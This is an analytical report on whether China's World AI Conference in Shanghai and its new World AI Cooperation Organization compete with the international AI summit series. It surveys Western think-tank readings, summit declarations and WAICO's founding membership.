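# Western think tanks on whether Shanghai's World AI Conference rivals the international AI summits

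## The Shanghai conference, the AI summits and what "rival" could mean

The World AI Conference (WAIC) is a trade fair and policy conference on artificial intelligence, held in Shanghai every year since 2018. China's government has used it to issue a short statement of principles (the Shanghai Declaration, 2024) and a thirteen-point programme (the Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025), and to found an intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization or WAICO (2026). Governments have also met at a separate series of AI summits, held at Bletchley Park in England (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). Researchers at Western think tanks have asked whether Beijing is building a competitor to those summits. The answer depends a good deal on how one views the Shanghai conference and what one means by competing.

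### The Shanghai conference

WAIC grew out of industrial policy. In July 2017 China's central government published its first dedicated AI strategy, which aimed to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Shanghai's city government followed with its own plan that October, and the first conference opened in September 2018. Thome (2026), in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, traces this history for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington institute that follows Chinese politics. A city plan for 2019–2021 listed WAIC among several "hub-type innovation platforms" meant to attract talent and resources from abroad. The conference had only the beginnings of a foreign policy role. In a letter to the 2018 conference, President Xi Jinping called on countries to cooperate on the legal, security, employment and ethical problems that AI would bring.

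WAIC is still mostly a fair. *Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage at 2024 WAIC* (Gong, 2024) divides that year's programme into four parts: talks and forums, an exhibition, a contest with awards, and demonstrations for visitors to try. There is also an academic conference for research papers. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, reports that the organisers announced more than 1,400 guests, over 140 forums and more than 300 product debuts for 2026. Governance is a modest part of the programme. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter on AI safety in China from a group that itself hosts a forum at WAIC, counted 16 forums on safety and governance out of more than 100 in 2025, up from 15 in 2024.

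The conference gained a diplomatic part in 2024, when the organisers lengthened its title to "World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance" and ministers met there for the first time. Concordia AI reports that the 2025 ministerial session drew more than 30 countries and international organisations. The 2026 session was held the day after the conference opened, and *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, names an assistant foreign minister as a speaker.

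UNIDO (2024), the UN's industrial development agency, whose head attended that year, names as the conference's hosts the ministries of foreign affairs, education, science and technology, and industry; the state planning commission; the internet regulator; the Chinese Academy of Sciences; the national association for science and technology; and the city of Shanghai. With both the foreign and industry ministries as hosts, the conference can serve diplomatic and commercial ends at once, and much of the disagreement among analysts comes from looking at only one of these purposes.

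The conference's main speakers have become more senior. Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranked official, opened it in 2024 and 2025, and Concordia AI notes that he was the most senior official to have attended by then. President Xi Jinping gave the keynote in July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) that the audience included heads of state and government. The foreign guests have also become more senior. For 2024, the ministry's *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024) listed the president of Brazil's supreme court and the heads of a development bank and a UN agency. Xinhua's *2026 World AI Conference opens in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the speakers that year included the president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres.

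Americans have also taken part in WAIC. Elon Musk debated Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, there in 2019, Henry Kissinger spoke in a later year, and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt came in 2025. Thome found none of the earlier Western technologists and former officials at the 2026 conference.

### The AI summit series

The summits have no permanent location. Each host chooses the title, the theme and much of the guest list, and the series has changed character with every move.

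At Bletchley, on 1 and 2 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks from "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and to support a network of research on their safety. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, lists China and the United States among the participants.

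The Seoul summit in May 2024 produced two government texts. Leaders of ten countries and the EU, including the United States but not China, adopted the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which the UK government published as co-host. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU, again including the United States but not China, agreed to work out shared thresholds at which a model's capabilities would pose severe risks, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Sixteen companies from several parts of the world, including China, also promised to publish safety frameworks. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, China took part in person and joined the discussions on safety.

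China's absence from the ministers' statement at Seoul is more significant than its absence from the leaders' declaration. The leaders who attended the first day's session issued the declaration in their own names, and China's was not among them, so its absence from that text need not reflect a refusal to sign. The ministers' session was wider, with representatives from 30 countries on the programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China joined those discussions but was not among the statement's signatories.

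The positions reversed in Paris, where China sent a vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, and signed the final statement, while the United States and Britain declined to sign, as RTHK (2025), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reported. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* stresses that the two countries had very different reasons, and quotes a British spokesperson's complaint that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance". The French hosts had moved the agenda from severe risk towards investment, public-interest AI, energy and jobs. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published a list of 60 signatories, made up of 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission, but CSIS counts 61.

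The New Delhi summit in February 2026 was the largest of the four, with about 118 countries taking part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). Its declaration deals mainly with affordable access, skills, science and economic growth. The summit's outputs are voluntary: a charter on spreading access to AI, a shared collection of successful uses, and a library of safety tools. The declaration text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsements, including those of China and the United States.

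| Summit text | Signatories | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | No | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | No | Yes |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission | Yes | No |
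| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes |

Each of the two powers has signed texts from three of the four summits. China is therefore part of the summit series as well as the host of the Shanghai conference, and its three signatures count against the claim that it set up its own meeting because others shut it out.

The AI summit series continues in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) calls it the fifth international summit on AI governance. The United Arab Emirates is to host in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026).

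### Four ways to be a rival, and one way not to be

Calling WAIC a rival to the summits can mean several things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

"Rival" may mean that the two compete for guests. Signs of this would be ministers or scientists attending one and skipping the other, or organisers picking clashing dates. The dates have not clashed. WAIC has met in July in each of the last three years, and the summits have met in November, May and February. There was still considerable overlap among scientists in 2025, when Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell all spoke in Shanghai. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that came out of the Bletchley summit. Thome's observation about 2026 is the best sign of a split so far, but it concerns a few famous names and provides little evidence about officials.

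"Rival" could also mean that both meetings serve the same purpose, getting governments to agree in general terms on how to govern AI. Declarations that cover the same subjects would be evidence for this. There was little overlap in 2023, since Bletchley dealt mostly with dangerous capabilities and WAIC had no ministerial meeting. By 2026 there was a lot, and the summits' agenda had changed as much as Shanghai's. Li Qiang's proposals at WAIC 2024 included help for developing countries to build their own AI capacity, and cheap AI services for small firms and the public. India's hosts put much the same aims at the centre of the New Delhi Declaration. This overlap need not make the meetings rivals, since several bodies can work on access to AI without harm unless governments have to choose where to send their officials and money.

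Two groupings could also be rivals in the sense that joining one makes it hard to join the other, in which case their membership lists should hardly overlap. This test is hard to apply to WAIC and the summit series, which have no members, and easier to apply to WAICO, which does. The limited evidence suggests that governments take part in several groupings at once. Kazakhstan signed the summit declarations in Paris and New Delhi, joined a US-led technology initiative in June 2026, and sent its president to speak in Shanghai three weeks later.

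The most serious claim is that the conference and the summits promote opposed rules. Evidence for this would be a provision in one text that a signatory of the other could not honour. The texts might conflict over who makes the rules: states alone (multilateral governance) or states together with companies, experts and civil society (multistakeholder governance). Analysts commonly place China in the first camp. Yet China signed the Paris statement, which praises an "open, multi-stakeholder and inclusive approach" and which the United States and Britain refused to sign. The New Delhi text has similar language. Neither document is binding, so the signatures show only that China did not object to the wording strongly enough to refuse.

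Reports of a contest over AI rules often concern a challenge to the United States rather than to the summits. AsiaOne's *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026) describes Xi as using WAIC to challenge American influence over the rules for AI. That may well be right, but the United States is only one participant in the summits, and sometimes a reluctant one, so a challenge to American influence is not necessarily a challenge to the summits in Paris, New Delhi or Geneva.

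The two meetings may instead be complements, with different tasks and many of the same guests. If so, organisers or participants would pass work from one to the other, and there are a few instances of this. The signatories of the Paris statement named the 2025 World AI Conference (WAIC) among the "next AI milestones" at which they would follow up their commitments. The same sentence also lists a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO forum and a UN event, so the mention may be little more than courtesy, and the United States did not sign the statement. The New Delhi Declaration does not mention WAIC. A more practical link is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of Chinese institutions that presents itself as the counterpart of other countries' AI safety institutes. It debuted at the Paris summit and, according to Concordia AI, ran the first WAIC plenary on safety five months later.

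### What analysts compare Shanghai with

Much of the think-tank writing on Chinese AI diplomacy sets it beside something other than the summit series. Three comparisons come up often.

The UN process has two parts, which member states promised in the 2024 Global Digital Compact. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all 193 member states, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who report on the evidence and, by choice, make no policy recommendations. China's 2025 Action Plan called for the early launch of both, so the question of whether Shanghai undercuts the UN concerns a process that Beijing says it supports.

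The Global Partnership on AI is a group of governments formed in 2020. It has since combined its work with that of the OECD, the organisation of mostly wealthy market democracies. The leaders at Seoul named the Partnership among the bodies through which they meant to cooperate. China is not a member, so a comparison with the Partnership sets Chinese initiatives against a group of like-minded states. The summits since Paris have not resembled such a group.

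Pax Silica is a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration, and after a second meeting in June 2026 it had 24 signatories, with Kazakhstan and the EU among the newest. Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise worried that Pax Silica and WAICO together would push the whole debate into two camps. Their worry was about two organisations with lists of adherents, not about the summits or the trade fair.

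*The AI Governance Arms Race* (Csernatoni, 2024), published by Carnegie Europe three months after the first High-Level Meeting in Shanghai, discusses competing summits and the "pageantry" around them. It lists Bletchley, Seoul, Paris, a G7 summit and a UN event as examples, but not WAIC. This suggests that in late 2024 even a specialist on AI summits did not count WAIC among them.

Carnegie Europe is part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, one of the large foreign-policy institutes in Washington. The other institutes that matter most here are the Brookings Institution, which also covers domestic policy; the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which both have a strong interest in defence; and the Council on Foreign Relations, a membership body based in New York. Carnegie takes no institutional positions on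 public policy, and Brookings says each publication reflects only its authors' views, so a paper from either does not represent the institution's view. Brookings also discloses that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are among its donors.

The institutes also take part in the events and discussions they write about. Carnegie co-hosted a workshop on AI emergencies on the sidelines of WAIC 2025 with Concordia AI and two centres at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Brookings commentary by Tanner and colleagues is partly a briefing paper and partly a record of a closed discussion in July 2026. The speakers are anonymous, so readers cannot tell who made the harsher remarks about China's and America's plans.

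## How analysts read the 2024 declaration and the 2025 action plan

The Shanghai Declaration and the Action Plan are both short and non-binding, but analysts have found very different intentions in them. Most compared the two texts with American policy, and few with what governments signed at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris or New Delhi. That choice shaped what they concluded about Beijing.

### What the two texts contain

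The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) has five sections, on development, safety, governance, public participation and social well-being. It uses "we" throughout ("we agree", "we will") but lists no signatories, and it ends with the hope that governments, scientists and companies will respond. Much of it concerns the rights of states, including each country's right to regulate AI according to its own conditions and the equal right of all countries to develop and use it. It also calls on foreign suppliers to obey the laws of the countries they sell to. The safety section deals mainly with data protection, hacking, disinformation and criminal use.

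The *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in 2025, is more specific than the 2024 declaration. It covers computing infrastructure, open-source software, energy use and public services, among other topics. But it assigns no tasks to Chinese agencies and sets no budget or deadlines. It mentions neither the AI summits nor WAICO.

| Subject | Shanghai Declaration (2024) | Action Plan (2025) |
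|---|---|---|
| United Nations | "Main channel" for AI governance | "Main channel", with an early start for the UN's AI panel and dialogue |
| Safety | Data protection, cybersecurity, criminal use; tests according to risk | Risk testing, tiered rules, emergency response, traceable AI services |
| Developing countries | More representation and a stronger voice | Infrastructure, joint laboratories, training, shared datasets |
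| Technical standards | Sharing of standards between industries | Support for three international standards bodies, with a role for industry |
| Companies and experts | Invited to play their "due roles" | A "multi-stakeholder" model of dialogue and exchange |

Premier Li Qiang announced the WAICO proposal separately, in his speech at the opening of the 2025 conference (Cao, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, in the state-run China Daily, 2025). TechNode's *China proposes new global AI cooperation organization headquarter planned in Shanghai* (2025) lists WAICO's aims as stronger governance, attention to the needs of the Global South and a narrower digital divide, and gives Shanghai as its tentative headquarters. Concordia AI found the details and timetable vague, and for most of the following year analysts had only a proposal to assess.

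### 2024: a declaration that few analysts discussed

The most direct reading of the Declaration is *China's ambitions for global AI governance* (2024) by Huw Roberts, a researcher at Oxford and at RUSI, a British defence and security institute. East Asia Forum published the essay, and the Bangladesh Post reprinted it that September. Roberts found that the Declaration "carries little significance" when read alone but matters as part of a series of Chinese texts. The series began with Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 and continued with a UN General Assembly resolution on capacity-building. The texts are all vague, but together they put the UN at the centre of AI governance and present China as a champion of the Global South.

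Roberts thought China was mostly reacting to events, whereas other commentators had taken the series as a sign of strength. Western states had led most of the earlier work on AI principles, including at the OECD and the G7, and had sometimes meant to keep China out. ChatGPT then surprised Chinese officials and turned AI governance from a fringe subject into a priority for world leaders, including the British prime minister who called the Bletchley summit. By early 2023 Beijing had reason to worry about the technology and about being left out of the talks on it.

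The comparison is with Western-led institutions, including the summits. Roberts cited China's refusal to sign at Seoul, suggesting that it might show a reluctance to engage in anything that neither China nor the UN leads. That explanation now looks weaker, because China signed at the other three summits, which Britain, France and India led. The argument that China feared exclusion fits the later record better, since a government with that fear would want to join as many forums as possible.

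Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, explained the Bletchley signature in much the same way in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024). He pointed out that the Bletchley Declaration placed no new requirements on signatories and that Chinese officials had often worried about being excluded from international rule-making. Signing kept China involved, whatever its leaders thought of the risks.

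Sheehan writes about how concern over catastrophic risk grew among Chinese scientists and officials. The essay mentions WAIC only in passing, as the largest platform for that debate in 2024, and does not mention the Shanghai Declaration. Sheehan's interest in the conference was the disagreement among its speakers. Wen Gao, who heads a major AI laboratory, called human-level general AI a distant possibility, while the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Bowen Zhou of the Shanghai AI Lab wanted research to shift urgently towards safety. In a report released at the conference, the Shanghai AI Lab also urged governments to fund tools for assessing AI risks and to share them internationally. In Sheehan's account, the same Chinese scientists and companies raised the same concerns at Bletchley, Seoul and Shanghai, with no suggestion that the events were rivals.

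Sheehan's remark that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security" also helps in reading the Declaration. Its section called "Maintaining AI safety" mostly concerns data, networks and public opinion, though a reader familiar with the Bletchley text may expect it to deal with dangerous capabilities in advanced models.

Csernatoni left WAIC off her list of competing summits that October, but her criticism of those summits would also apply to it. She objected to high-profile meetings that overlap and end in voluntary promises. She wanted each body to keep to what it does best, with the summits pushing for binding treaties on high-risk technologies and the UN working on unequal access to AI. The Shanghai Declaration covers both subjects and is not binding, so by her argument it adds to the problem. She ascribed no special motive to Beijing, describing China as one of several powers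 trying to set standards that suit them, and as a regulator whose rules on audits and disclosure already matter abroad.

### Early 2025: a Chinese place in the summit process

A month before the Action Plan appeared, Carnegie published the best evidence that China wanted to take part in the summit process. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied the China AI Safety and Development Association, the coalition that debuted alongside the Paris summit. They drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents.

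The British and American safety institutes test advanced models. The Chinese association did not appear to be set up for that, although some of its member institutions run their own tests. Its main job was to represent China in talks with its foreign counterparts. Singer and colleagues concluded that the government backed it mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions, though many of the scientists involved were sincerely worried about catastrophic risks. They also saw the association as a sign that Beijing was willing to discuss advanced AI outside the UN, its usual preferred forum. This comparison with the summit process suggests that China wanted to take part in it.

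The paper called the July 2025 conference an early "litmus test" of how seriously China's top leaders took the risks of advanced AI, and of whether concrete commitments would follow. The result was mixed. Scientists had a more prominent platform for their warnings, but the Action Plan offers little sign that they influenced policy. At the association's plenary on safety, Concordia AI reports, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Zheng Nanning, an expert who had briefed the Politburo in April, warned that AI systems able to improve themselves might escape human control. The Action Plan mentions neither danger. Its point on safety calls for risk assessment, testing and emergency response in general terms, without committing anyone to a date or a threshold.

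### Summer 2025: convergence or replacement

The United States published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, three days before China's, and most analysts read the two together. They disagreed even on whether the timing was deliberate. Graham Brookie of the Atlantic Council, a Washington institute with a strong interest in alliances, thought it was deliberate. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher just back from Shanghai, thought it was probably a coincidence, although he wondered whether Beijing had chosen the words "action plan" with the American document in mind.

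*The AI Action Plans*, published by the online law and security forum Just Security, argues that the American and Chinese plans converge. Both governments want businesses across the economy to use AI, both promote exports and open-source models, and both treat safety as a real concern that should not slow development. The essay bases this on a close reading of the two plans. China's mentions "AI Plus", its domestic campaign to spread AI through industry, and repeatedly calls for open-source cooperation. The essay sees market share and influence over technical standards as the motive, and WAICO as a bridge to the Global South and a way to fill the space left by "America First". It finds that the two countries differ in whom they would supply, with Washington favouring governments that join its "AI alliance" and copy its export controls.

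The day before the Action Plan came out, Daniels and Dohmen (2025) argued in *China's Overlooked AI Strategy* that open models such as DeepSeek's R1, which anyone may download and modify, were changing the balance of international influence. By urging the world to share open-source software, the plan also helps China, which gives away some of the best of it.

The weakness in Just Security's comparison is that the two plans are different kinds of document. The American plan directs federal agencies, while the Chinese plan addresses other countries and is treated in the essay as an indicator of where policy is heading rather than as orders. The essay finds the American plan more detailed on safety, but that may reflect the type of document more than how seriously either government takes the subject. The essay also has little bearing on the summits, since two governments can have the same industrial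 policy and still want different institutions.

Brookie's reading is much darker. In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action plans*, he wrote that China means "to ultimately replace" today's rules-based, multistakeholder order with one centred on state control. His short entry cites no provision of the plan in support. Several of his colleagues offered more to go on:

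- Kenton Thibaut described years of Chinese work to build coalitions of developing countries that vote its way at the UN, alongside packages of equipment, finance and training from firms such as Huawei.
- Iria Puyosa noted that calls for "secure" data flows in Chinese policy often signal a wish to keep data under state control. She added that digital rights groups in Africa and Latin America often object when their governments adopt such rules.
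- Trisha Ray suggested that China might soon launch an "ICANN for AI", after the organisation that coordinates internet domain names. China and other emerging powers spent years opposing ICANN because they thought the United States controlled it.

Ray's comparison with ICANN is loose, because ICANN manages a single system of names that every internet user needs, and AI has no equivalent that a body in Shanghai could manage. Companies and technical experts also play a large part in running ICANN, whereas China proposed an organisation of governments.

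Like the convergence essay, the Atlantic Council collection compares Beijing with Washington. The summits come up once, when Mark Scott cites the Bletchley Declaration as proof that the two powers can agree on something.

The Action Plan partly supports Brookie. Its eleventh point calls for a "multilateral" system of digital governance that respects national sovereignty. The thirteenth promises a "multi-stakeholder" model, which Webster found interesting because China has usually resisted that idea for the internet. But the thirteenth point offers companies and researchers only dialogue, exchanges and shared platforms. They help write rules only under the eighth point, on technical standards, which stresses the role of industry. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026), a later analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, concludes that Beijing's framework gives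 limited attention to non-governmental actors. That seems fair for the Action Plan, except on standards. Neither Shanghai document uses the phrase "human rights".

The word "replace" is harder to defend, because the institutions that the plan names already exist: the UN, its telecommunications agency, and two long-established standards organisations, ISO and IEC. A government that wanted to tear down the present order would be unlikely to give them so much work. Brookie's colleagues describe an attempt to gain influence inside existing bodies and change what they decide. That could matter just as much as replacing them, but it calls for a different response.

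### The UN as "main channel"

The phrase "main channel" already appeared in the 2024 Shanghai Declaration. It leaves room for other channels, but read literally, it ranks them all below the UN, including the AI summits. China has still attended the summits so far.

In *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan*, an interview with Hendrix (2025), Webster gave two reasons for Beijing's preference for the UN. The principled reason is that every country belongs to it. The self-interested one is that China has a permanent seat on the Security Council and can veto what it dislikes. But the UN's new AI panel and dialogue come under the General Assembly, where no state has a veto and decisions depend on winning votes. Thibaut's account of patient coalition-building therefore explains Beijing's preference better than the veto does.

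Webster doubted that the plan would change much, because it committed the Chinese government to nothing specific, no other government had signed on, and much of it was "vibes-based". He saw mostly continuity with what Chinese diplomats had been saying for years about sovereignty and solidarity with developing countries. He also noticed an unresolved tension between openness and the familiar demand that technology stay "controllable". Wong and Fedasiuk, in War on the Rocks, allowed that China's engagement might be "more performative than substantive" but expected it to bring diplomatic benefits anyway.

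Webster also compared China's approach with Washington's, but he found a sharp contrast where the Just Security essay had found similarity. The Americans wrote about winning a race, while the Chinese wrote about working together. The two readings are compatible because the essay compared economic aims and Webster compared what each government offered the rest of the world.

### Late 2025 and early 2026: from a plan to an organisation

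Xi himself presented the WAICO proposal at the Asia-Pacific economic summit in South Korea. According to Modern Diplomacy's *China Proposes World AI Organization as U.S. Skips APEC Summit* (2025), he described WAICO as a body that would set governance rules and make AI a "public good". President Trump had met Xi and then flown home before the summit. The contrast between the two countries' diplomacy drew more comment than anything in the proposal.

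Searches by name found no piece specifically on WAIC from CSIS, CNAS, the Council on Foreign Relations or Brookings between July 2024 and mid-July 2026. The Council's and Brookings' work on China and AI dealt directly with the US-China relationship. In his column *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, the Council's president, Michael Froman, argued that the two countries may be running different races. In his account, American firms pursue ever more capable general models, while China puts AI into factories, where it installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with 34,000 in the United States. He advised Americans to be less complacent about their lead in models and warned that China's control of critical minerals gives it leverage. Brookings' *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* (2026) recommended limited cooperation against shared dangers, above all from terrorists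 and other non-state groups. It proposed non-binding safety guidelines, some exchange of intelligence on threats, and an emergency hotline. It also recommended that Washington use such talks to assert its leadership in global AI governance.

Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argued that China's influence in international organisations will grow as Washington turns away from them, but that the organisations may come to matter less, which the replacement reading tends to miss. The two powers would still need to deal with each other directly on the hardest problems. Beijing could therefore become much more influential in AI governance but benefit little from it.

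Arindrajit Basu's *China's Pivot on Global AI*, published in May 2026 in a Carnegie series on digital democracy, gave the fullest account of what WAICO might be for. Basu (2026) argued that China had moved beyond exporting equipment and now also wanted to shape norms and institutions. Basu expected Beijing to use the organisation to build a preliminary consensus among its members, and then to coordinate their positions at the UN. It would probably also link China's existing AI cooperation centres, such as the one in Shanghai for the BRICS group of emerging economies and another with Laos.

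Basu's evidence came from China's record at the UN and its earlier diplomacy on internet governance. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI and development by consensus. China and Zambia also chair a group of some eighty countries and UN entities that promotes AI capacity-building. Basu thinks China wants to spread a model of AI governance that entrenches state control, and offers training and infrastructure to make it attractive. This essay, too, compares China with Washington, and it mentions Paris and New Delhi only as places where American officials talked about winning the race and selling American technology.

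If Basu is right, WAICO would work as a caucus where like-minded governments agree on a position before negotiating elsewhere. It would then compete more with other groupings at the UN than with the summits, where states sign voluntary texts and do not vote. "Main channel" would also have a practical meaning, since governments would prepare in Shanghai what the UN decides. A test of this prediction will be whether WAICO's members take common positions at the UN's AI dialogue in May 2027.

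Basu doubted that developing countries would fully follow Beijing. Many buy Chinese AI products and attend Chinese seminars, but they also value human rights safeguards and want to remain free to work with Europe and the United States. He wrote that they had not backed the new institutions Beijing proposed, but eight weeks later 29 states founded WAICO. His broader doubt may well still be justified, because a government can join an organisation for the training and equipment without accepting its host's ideas about who should control AI.

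## How analysts read the founding of a Shanghai-based AI organisation in 2026

China's proposal became a treaty on 16 July 2026, the day before the World AI Conference opened, when representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai. No G7 member signed. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. Analysts now had a legal text, a list of members and a speech by Xi Jinping to work from, but they still disagreed about how seriously to take the new body.

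### What the agreement sets up

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, has gone through the agreement article by article. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its functions include capacity-building, joint open-source work and a platform to match members that need AI with members that can supply it. It is also meant to align members' "AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards".

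WAICO's Council makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out. The Council needs a quorum of two-thirds of the members and must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. China therefore has no formal veto, though it will have plenty of influence because it devised the organisation and hosts it.

Members will pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, but the Council has not yet set the amounts. WAICO may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if this does not distort its purposes. A member must give at least a year's notice and settle its dues before leaving. Membership therefore commits a government to more than the AI summits, such as those at Bletchley and New Delhi, which have produced only voluntary texts.

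The agreement partly supports Basu's expectation, from two months earlier, that Beijing would use WAICO to prepare common positions for the UN. WAICO's functions include building policy consensus among members and promoting "convergence" with the UN process. Magliveras goes further and suggests that WAICO could adopt binding rules, which the UN would find hard to ignore. That looks a long way off, because its functions are about coordinating rules and the Council has not yet started work.

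### Who signed and who stayed away

The fullest list of members comes from SESEC, an office that follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* names the 29 original signatories and eight more that signed at the end of July.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
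|---|---|---|
| Asia (as SESEC groups it) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | South Africa, Lesotho, Mozambique, Zambia, Kenya, Ethiopia, Congo (Brazzaville), Cameroon, Senegal, Algeria | Togo, Tanzania, Sudan |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
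| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

Ten of the original 29 signatories are African, and only Asia supplied more. Yet in an account of a closed discussion that Brookings published in August, Tanner and colleagues record participants as noting that few African states had joined. That is true only in the sense that most African governments, including those of Nigeria, Egypt and Rwanda, have not signed. The participants also thought that the signatories were concentrated among large emerging economies. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa fit that description, but Laos, Lesotho and Nicaragua do not.

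*China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), a paper from the British foreign-affairs institute Chatham House, wrongly counts all 29 founders as countries of the Global South, and gives Russia as an example. Belarus and Serbia do not fit the label well either. Some of these governments may have joined more because of their existing close political ties with Beijing than for training and equipment.

Britain, South Korea, France, India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates have each hosted an AI summit since 2023 or will host one by 2028, and none of them is on the list of WAICO members. India's absence is the most striking, because WAICO presents itself as a body for developing countries and India is the largest of them. These absences are some evidence that WAICO and the summits have different sponsors, but they do not show that governments must choose between the two, since China and Kazakhstan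 belong to WAICO and also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration.

Many governments came to Shanghai without signing anything. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations. Thailand's prime minister spoke at the opening ceremony, but Thailand is not on SESEC's list. The conference attracts more governments than the organisation does, which is a good reason to judge them separately.

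### What a signature is worth

The July signing made Basu's remark that developing countries had not backed China's new institutions out of date, but signing a treaty of this kind mainly shows that a government intends to join. Ratification, which usually requires domestic approval, makes the treaty binding on that government. Chinese accounts that call every signatory a founding member omit this distinction.

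Some of the later signatures also took little political effort. According to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while the other six states signed through their ambassadors to China or, in Vietnam's case, the diplomat temporarily in charge of the embassy. Those six signatures are just as valid but are weak evidence of their governments' enthusiasm.

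The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force. China's legislature approved it in early November. In Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China was the first to ratify and that WAICO had 38 founding members, one more than SESEC lists. The spokesperson did not name the extra state. Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026) reports that Russia's government issued a decision to accept the agreement, published on 18 November, and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing. One more ratification should be enough to bring the agreement into force.

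Such a low threshold lets WAICO start early, but Magliveras warns that it could start with only three members, and that its future would be in doubt if membership did not then grow substantially. The first two ratifications are weak evidence for or against Basu's doubts, because China proposed the organisation and Russia had political reasons to support it. Ratification by Kenya, Indonesia or Brazil would be better evidence that developing countries want WAICO enough to pay for it.

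### What Xi offered

Xi gave the conference's opening speech the day after the signing. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists three pledges for the next five years. China will offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, and will help 30 countries use MAZU, an AI weather-warning system. It will also develop centres for applying AI with six regional groupings: BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, and those of Southeast Asia, the Arab states, Africa, and Latin America and the Caribbean.

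These promises are modest. The training comes to 1,000 places a year, or about 27 for each of the other 37 founding members if they received every place. Part of the third pledge builds on existing work, since Shanghai already has an AI centre for BRICS.

Xi made the pledges on behalf of China, not WAICO. According to the ministry's account, China is offering them to developing countries in general, whether or not they join. This weakens the suspicion that Beijing is buying members, but it also leaves WAICO without a programme of its own. Participants in the Brookings discussion therefore had a fair point when they called WAICO more an exercise in optics than a set of clear commitments. They thought China had done more for other countries' AI capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy. Their judgement fits the pledges better than it fits the agreement, which commits members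 to paying contributions.

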